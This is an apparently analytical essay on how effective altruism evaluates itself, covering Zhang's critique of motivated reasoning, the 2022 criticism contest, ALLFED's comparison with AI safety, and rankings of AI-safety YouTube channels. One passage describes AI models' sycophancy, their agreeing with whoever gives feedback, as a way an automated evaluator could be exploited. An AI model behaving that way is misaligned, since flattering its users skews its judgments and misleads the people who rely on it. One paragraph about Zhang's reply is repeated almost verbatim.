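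This defends founders better than it defends their funders. A founder may need to believe in a project to work on it for years, but a donor can pay for a trial without sharing that belief. The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the leaders whose conviction turned out to be right. The projects Zhang criticised were mostly past this stage. Giving What We Can, for example, had years of donation records by 2015.

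The same commenter doubted that outside evaluation would work, because good evaluators are probably as scarce as good leaders. Whatever makes an organisation's work hard to do well could make that work just as hard to evaluate. The medical consultant's story supports this, since peer reviewers had examined the article and found nothing wrong.

After Zhang replied that the problems looked like bias rather than noise, the commenter became less confident in the objection. Zhang conceded in turn that if the failures came from noise, or from incompetence unrelated to judgement, attempts to remove bias would have no effect or do harm.

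An evaluator can be useful without being better than the people who made the estimate, as long as the evaluator's errors are not biased in the same direction. Adding more evaluators who share a bias would not help, any more than polling more cryptocurrency optimists would. Some checks also take much less effort than the work they examine. When Cotra asked some of 80,000 Hours' users more detailed questions, some gave the organization significantly less credit than it had claimed.

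It may be harder to find outsiders who want the job. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal (2024) argues that people who reject a view have little reason to spend weeks criticising it carefully, and that a lot of criticism of EA is therefore hostile or lazy and very unlikely to convince a believer. As a critic of EA, especially of its views on AI risk, titotal has no obvious motive to exaggerate this. The argument extends Zhang's point about selection, because the people willing to study an EA project in depth are mostly those who already think it matters. Paying sceptics is one way around this, though it makes them dependent on whoever pays.

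Members may also enjoy criticism too much. One reader of Zhang's post noticed a strong urge to upvote any substantive comment critical of EA, and pride in belonging to a community that rewards such posts. The reader suspected this came mostly from a sense that self-criticism is part of the group's identity, and wondered whether a polemic by an outsider would have done as well. Another commenter agreed that criticism of EA sometimes gets more attention than it deserves, but thought Zhang's post made a good point. The post was among the Forum's highest-rated that month.

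*Criticism is sanctified in EA*, a later Forum post, goes further and argues that readers should count the costs of criticism as they would those of any other intervention. Criticism may discourage someone who would have done useful work, and critics have motives too, which may include defending their territory. This is a reason to prefer criticism that others can check, such as pointing out an error in a spreadsheet, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on the critic's motives.

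### Zhang's verdict a year later

In a comment about a year after the post, Zhang judged that it had probably not been worth his time to write or other people's time to read. He named three problems. The first two came from private critics, and he accepted both:

- The post treated "EAs" as a single body. A relatively small core makes the most important decisions about research and funding, and very few, if any, of the analyses he had criticised came from that core.
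- It looked only at things people had done, whereas EA's biggest problems look more like failures to act. Criticising only actions may make people even more reluctant to act.
- It had produced "a lot of heat", but he knew of no clearer thinking on an important decision and no better action that had come from it.

He offered a partial defence on the first two points, arguing that it is hard to criticise reasoning that the core keeps private, or projects that nobody started. If a funder wrongly turns down a proposal, there is usually no published estimate to criticise. He thought both problems were correcting themselves to some extent, as the core was publishing more of its reasoning and the movement had become readier to act. He said he would make his future critiques more precise and recommend specific changes.

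An anonymous commenter thought Zhang was being too hard on himself. The commenter noted that eleven other Forum posts had cited his, and that readers he didn't know might have changed their minds without telling him. The commenter added that progress on EA's structural problems might come slowly, through many small changes of mind, and thought that insisting on precise, practical recommendations would mean losing much valuable criticism.

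Zhang answered that EA is small and that he would have heard of at least one large change. The strength of this argument depends on how reliably he hears about such changes. If the post had changed five large decisions, and he had a 50% chance of hearing about each, he would miss all five about 3% of the time. With a 10% chance for each, he would miss all five about 59% of the time. The commenter mainly had in mind small changes among strangers, which Zhang would be even less likely to hear about.

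Zhang was not impressed that other posts had cited his either, because if none of those posts improved anyone's thinking, they only multiplied the wasted time. He thought his post had also helped make EA spend too much time discussing itself. He answered the argument that no single post could fix such deep problems by saying that if this was foreseeable, it counted against his decision to write one.

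Another reply pointed to the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest of 2022 as a possible effect of the post, which the contest's announcement had cited. But *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, by Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), had first described the contest in March, and it cited a comment from Zhang's running thread of short notes on the Forum instead. That comment had also prompted a proposal for red-teaming fellowships, which inspired a separate Red Team Challenge. Zhang therefore seems to have had some influence on both projects, but more through the comment than through the post.

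### What the contests and evaluations changed

The formal announcement, *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022), announced a planned $100,000 in prizes and invited entries from people with no ties to EA. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. One judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points, but also found that most critics repeated each other and that some complaints dated back to 2011. He thought the repetition could mean either that EA ignores its critics or that critics don't read one another. He and others planned a public tracker so that valid criticisms wouldn't be forgotten.

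Some contest entries did what Zhang had asked for. One was an extensive critique of the community-building work of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was on his list and also helped run the contest. A judge praised it for describing problems he had seen himself, though he said he hadn't yet read it in full.

But the organisers also decided what kind of criticism to reward. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praises them for paying for public criticism, then asks readers to notice what the announcement said it would and would not reward. A group of critics within the movement later argued that EA welcomes "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate an intervention 12% higher, and resists "deep" ones that question its basic approach. Another member defended specific criticism, arguing that it leads to a clear conclusion, such as cancelling a programme, and lowers the status of identifiable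 people. A sweeping critique may be easier to applaud because it threatens nobody in particular.

One losing entry, written under a pseudonym because its author feared harm to their career, warned about the political and ethical risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The contest's money came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried's fortune supported. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The entry looks better in hindsight, though it did not predict the fraud. A single entry out of 341 can't show that the judges protected their funder, but it does show why Zhang worried about who pays for evaluation.

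The clearest change to an estimate came from global health. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, pointed out that GiveWell's deworming model assumed that income gains would not shrink over time. GiveWell accepted the criticism, expected it to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and paid the institute a prize. It then opened a wider competition for critiques of its analyses, the Change Our Mind Contest. The institute had a motive to find fault because it was recommending a different charity at the time, but GiveWell could check the point for itself.

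In 2023, Giving What We Can evaluated several organisations that recommend charities or make grants. It decided not to rely on ACE's charity recommendations because ACE's process did not measure cost-effectiveness well enough, and this changed the advice donors received. However, Giving What We Can is itself part of EA, so it is not independent of the movement's shared assumptions, even though it is independent of the organisations it assesses.

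Other members still want outside reviewers. In May 2026 *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their …* proposed that EA organisations pay experts to review their work. A research mathematician agreed with the general idea but objected to buying reviews through the publisher Wiley, and hoped that people in EA would send more work to ordinary academic journals. Mathematics reviewers usually get 60 to 90 days or more for each article, whereas a reader of the proposal soon found a mistake in it, which the author corrected. Commenters can catch plain errors quickly, but they would probably miss a slant as subtle as the medical consultant's.

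People working on some causes may also be more willing than others to invite such scrutiny. A commenter on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* claimed that people in global health are far more willing to seek external audits than AI safety researchers, some of whom discourage dissent because they think there is little time left. The commenter cited one well-qualified critic whose posts had drawn almost no serious replies, but one example is too little evidence to establish a difference between two fields.

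## What the critique means for estimates of AI-safety work

Zhang thought that poor feedback, among other things, made motivated reasoning worse. AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, gets very little feedback on its ultimate goal. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can rerun history without a particular grant to see whether it mattered. Yet Zhang's post gives no example of an inflated estimate for an AI-safety project. He knew of few public cost-effectiveness analyses in longtermism, and the one he discussed came from an organisation that argued it could use extra money better than AI safety could.

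### ALLFED's comparison with AI safety

That organisation was ALLFED. Its model started from the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, or another catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and estimated how much ALLFED's work on emergency food would help. The model gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety, and about 60% confidence that the same would hold for the hundred-millionth dollar.

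In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) put his own inputs into the model and got about 50% for the extra dollar and 15% for the hundred-millionth, though he thought the 15% was probably too low. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED about how likely its costs were to overrun and how much its work would help in a disaster.

The fall from 95% to 50% may correspond to a large change in estimated value. Suppose uncertainty about ALLFED's advantage over AI safety per dollar follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The median estimate of someone 95% confident that ALLFED is better is then that it does 44 times as much good per dollar, and at 50% confidence the median estimate is that the two are equal. If the standard deviation is only a factor of three, the estimated advantage falls from about sixfold to none.

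This fits Zhang's prediction that a closer look usually lowers an organisation's estimate of itself. But AI safety was the alternative in this comparison and looked better after the correction, so the result does not show that anyone had overrated it. Sempere also mostly left out the organisations that an annual review of AI alignment charities already covered, so he tested few estimates from AI safety itself.

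He still thought the case for work like ALLFED's was "relatively solid" and appreciated having a model to disagree with. He called ALLFED unusually transparent, but that applies more to the model than to its accounts, since he had asked for its budget and staff numbers and got no answer.

### A price for reducing existential risk

ALLFED's figures came up again in 2026 in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, a Forum post about a website that ranks philanthropists by how many lives their donations save. The site assumed that spending $1.2 million on AI safety reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, at $150 each. The site's own figure was $137. GiveWell's charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so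 AI safety appears more than 30 times as cost-effective, even without counting future generations.

A commenter from ALLFED replied that its papers had used a median of $2.5 million for the same reduction in risk, and considered this pretty good agreement. Both figures are costs for AI safety, so their agreement doesn't help decide whether ALLFED is better. It is also weak evidence that either figure is right, because both could share errors from the same literature. The site's creator relied heavily on AI models to produce the estimates, and the models drew heavily on existing EA research.

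For ALLFED's own field, the commenter cited an estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities for a hypothetical project to show that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter. Her estimate works out to $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction, with a 70% confidence interval of $22,000 to $27 million, a range of about 1,200-fold. If the figure for AI safety is anywhere near as uncertain, a 30-fold lead over global health could easily be an error.

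The commenter acknowledged that ALLFED's papers had found ALLFED very likely to be more cost-effective than AI safety, while outside analyses had found the two "closer to on par". Sempere had found the same pattern five years earlier, though the commenter reported that Sempere now respects ALLFED more.

The site's creator then had two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, estimate ALLFED's impact. Most of the commenter's objections to the result would have raised ALLFED's score, but one identified an apparent inconsistency. When estimating benefits in this century, the models had marked down ALLFED's other projects because only its policy work had been evaluated. But when estimating long-term benefits, they had marked down the policy work because only the food pilots had been evaluated. Anyone can check an objection like this, whatever the objector's motives.

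The creator considered having AI models process such feedback automatically, but worried that people could exploit the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. The organisations with the most to gain would probably send the most feedback, so an automated evaluator could pick up their bias even with no stake in the outcome.

### Whether explicit numbers would help

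Most decisions about AI safety don't rest on published figures. Zhang asked three EA grantmakers about their work, and their answers matched his impression that EA relied mainly on judgement outside global health. He thought this made bias harder to see, and wrote that although numbers can mislead, it is "even easier to lie without them". He would be suspicious of a charity outside EA that asked people to judge it by its intuitions and special circumstances, and he thought EA deserved the same suspicion.

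A commenter who knew the AI field disagreed and suggested that longtermists build few models because their questions are hard to model. Zhang replied that a method can work badly in a field and still be the best one available. Drugs are harder to test than theories in physics, but this doesn't make a doctor's intuition more reliable than a clinical trial. He accepted that questions about the long-term future are harder to model than questions about global poverty, but he trusted the alternatives to modeling even less.

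Zhang replied that a method can work badly in a field and still be the best one available. Drugs are harder to test than theories in physics, but this doesn't make a doctor's intuition more reliable than a clinical trial. He accepted that questions about the long-term future are harder to model than questions about global poverty, but he trusted the alternatives even less.

The commenter has the better case on accuracy. If every important input is a guess, multiplying the guesses may give a worse answer than thinking about the decision as a whole, and Zhang offered no track record showing otherwise. But Zhang's main worry was whether other people could detect a bias, and explicit models help with that even when they are wrong. Sempere could find the inputs behind ALLFED's 95% because ALLFED had published them.

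To evaluate the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre whose subjects include AI, Sempere looked through its researchers' past work. He classified about five as "aligned", meaning roughly that they worked on what he considered valuable, and about 14 as unaligned or unproductive. He was unsure about four more. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". Readers can accept or reject such a judgement, but they can't change one input and see how the result changes.

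### Small chances and unknown signs

Another commenter under Zhang's post thought longtermism makes motivated reasoning especially easy. The commenter had once used rough cost-benefit reasoning to justify eating more animal products and being short with people, and noticed that the answer was nearly always the convenient one. The commenter saw people use longtermism to defend whatever they already wanted to do by saying it had a small chance of making a very good future more likely. Because the future could be so large, that argument seems to justify almost anything.

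Others replied that this doesn't follow, because someone who cares only about the long-term future still has to choose the action that improves its prospects most. If one project raises the chance of a good future by one in a million and another by ten in a million, the second is ten times better, and the fact that both chances are small doesn't justify choosing the first. One of them added that longtermism should leave people less freedom than most ethical views do.

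This reply treats the complaint as an objection to the theory, but the commenter accepted the theory and was describing how people use it. People can use the theory to rule out the worse project only if they can tell which one is worse. When nobody can measure either probability, a person who prefers the first project can sincerely estimate that it is better.

Some projects may also do harm. A commenter who worked at Open Philanthropy wrote that whenever they investigated an AI-related intervention on longtermist grounds, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. This is a counterexample to Zhang's impression that internal analyses are hardly ever negative. Zhang guessed that most people in AI governance were more optimistic than the commenter.

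Sempere described the case of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that advises US policymakers. When Open Philanthropy made the grant that founded the centre, it publicly warned that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. Sempere read testimony the centre's staff had given to Congress and found it thoughtful, but he couldn't tell whether it had affected policy.

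Small biases matter much more when it is unclear whether a project does good or harm. Suppose it does either a certain amount of good or the same amount of harm. If the chance of good is 51%, the expected benefit is 2% of that amount (51% minus 49%). At 55% it is 10%, and at 49% it is negative. Raising the chance of good from 51% to 55%, in a judgement nobody can check, therefore multiplies the estimate by five. That one bias can distort an estimate as much as small biases in a whole series of inputs. Zhang applied the same arithmetic to career changes. He thought people should be at most about 75% confident that a change inspired by an EA organisation was for the better, which halves its expected value, though he said he had made the numbers up.

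The Open Philanthropy commenter responded to the uncertainty by funding almost entirely indirect work, such as producing knowledge and training people. This makes sense if the people trained will later know better than today's funders which projects help. Otherwise, no one can tell whether training them helps, because no one can tell whether their projects will do good or harm. Asking former trainees what they would have done without the programme, as Cotra did with 80,000 Hours' users, would show whether the programme changed their careers, but not whether their later work made AI safer.

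### A ranking of AI-safety YouTube channels

In September 2025 two people tried to start a public charity evaluator for AI safety, modelled on GiveWell. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, began with videos because their audiences and costs are easier to measure than the effects of research or lobbying. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

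Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided by cost, which included the market value of unpaid time, and counted a channel's revenue as reducing its cost. Where creators sent no data, Abramovitch generally assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. He also set the three quality weights, partly through discussions with Chen:

- Qa is the importance of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and normal values run from 0.1 to 100.
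- Qf is how well the video conveys its message and how much the message matters. The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI-safety YouTuber, counts as 1, and normal values run from 0.01 to 10.
- Qm is how closely the message matches the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1.

The first two weights can each vary a thousandfold within their normal ranges, so together they can change a channel's score by a factor of a million. Abramovitch acknowledged that the weights were subjective and published a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own.

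The two most cost-effective creators were AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, both of which earned money from their videos. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar could buy about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or pay people on the world's average income to watch for 10 minutes. But neither benchmark is adjusted for quality, so the comparison exaggerates the channels' lead if advertisers could reach viewers who also deserve a weight above 1.

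Creators and other commenters soon disputed the inputs. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI-safety videos for YouTube and TikTok, raised most of the objections below, and Miles raised the one about his own channel.

| Disputed input | Ranking | Objection | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok watch time | Estimated from views | About ten times higher | Too low |
| Miles's costs and videos | $1 million; one channel | About $300,000; videos on another channel missing | Too low, by 12.5 to 14.8 times |
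| Future of Life Institute podcast | 17 million views | About 1 million; the rest belong to other videos | Too high |
| Share of podcasts watched | 33% | About 12% for Trazzi's most viewed | Too high |

Abramovitch stood by his treatment of costs. Trazzi counted only the $8,000 for four grant-funded weeks, while Abramovitch thought it fairer to count 13 weeks at the same rate, or $26,000. Even at $26,000, Trazzi's corrected watch time gives 160 viewer minutes per dollar instead of 18. Chen explained that the $1 million for Miles was meant to include ten years of earnings he could have made elsewhere.

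The errors went in both directions, which suggests haste more than a wish to make the field look good. But creators have more reason to report errors that lower their own scores than errors that raise them. In the table, the creator concerned reported each of the two errors that made a score too low, while Trazzi reported that the estimate of a rival's audience was too large. If evaluators rely on the organisations they assess for corrections, their estimates will tend to rise over time even if the original errors were random.

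The same thing happened with the weights when Trazzi raised the overall quality score of his YouTube channel from 0.2 to 2.7 and that of his TikTok videos from 0.1 to 1. He gave reasons, including the rates advertisers paid on his channel, and he halved one of the weights after a different commenter challenged it. Abramovitch said that creators generally wanted him to use methods that gave them better numbers, which he attributed partly to human nature.

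Abramovitch's own weights had a selection problem. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and that of Rational Animations a weight of 4, largely because about 50 people had all named Miles first when he asked them about AI-safety YouTubers. He later explained that he had met about 46 of them at a regular social event or at Mox, a San Francisco venue with ties to AI safety. Such people are likely to know Miles because he was the field's earliest YouTuber, and Abramovitch couldn't learn from them how many other viewers Miles's videos influenced.

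Commenters also questioned the use of viewer minutes as the unit. One compared it to counting bed nets instead of cases of malaria prevented. Another ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok videos first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video. Ranking the channels by whether viewers act might produce yet another order. Trazzi reported that a small channel's video asking viewers to email their representatives had led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, more than a similar collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations.

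The evaluators had interests too. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, and Abramovitch is one of the people who choose its grants. In his introduction to the ranking, Chen wrote that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might expand this work, perhaps with a fellowship at Mox. But Trazzi had a Manifund grant and scored badly, so the ranking did not simply favour Manifund's grantees. Abramovitch said he was usually biased against projects he considered free-spending. He had cited Trazzi's funding request as an example of wasteful spending, but he denied adjusting the weights to lower Trazzi's score.

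The clearer problem is how people used the results. Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers by saying that each dollar spent on AI-safety videos yields about 120 viewer minutes. That figure describes channels that already had an audience. One commenter had warned that an evaluation of the whole approach must also count the channels that failed. If five of the 20 fellows matched the 120-minute average and the other 15 attracted almost nobody, the fellowship would yield about 30 minutes per dollar, before counting the cost of running it.

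### 80,000 Hours reviews its own videos

One of the channels in the ranking, AI in Context, belongs to 80,000 Hours, which published its own review of the channel's first two long videos in December 2025. The first, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views, and 80,000 Hours estimated that it cost $0.11 per hour of viewing. The second, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and an estimated cost of $0.39 per hour. 80,000 Hours estimated the first video's total cost at about $160,000. This was higher than the $126,000 in Abramovitch's ranking, mostly because 80,000 Hours put a higher value on staff time.

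To compare the videos with its other work, 80,000 Hours had to judge the value of an hour spent watching them relative to an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply, but fewer of them would have found the organisation anyway. The review valued an hour of viewing at between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading. Viewing worth as much as an hour of reading therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. The review concluded that even at 1/300, the cost was toward the lower end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

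If a conclusion survives a 100-fold change in its most uncertain input, it may be very robust, or the standard may be too easy to meet. Here the standard was what 80,000 Hours pays for engagement in its other programmes, which the organisation had itself judged worth the money. If it had overrated them all, as it once overrated its career advice, the videos could meet the standard without being a good use of donations. The 100-fold range also covers only how an hour of viewing compares with an hour of reading, and both could be worth much less than the organisation believes.

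A reader who worked on animal welfare asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, since having many viewers did not mean that anything had changed. The review's author agreed and said the team had not yet settled on a final measure of success, so "we don't know how much impact we're having". The author called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two.
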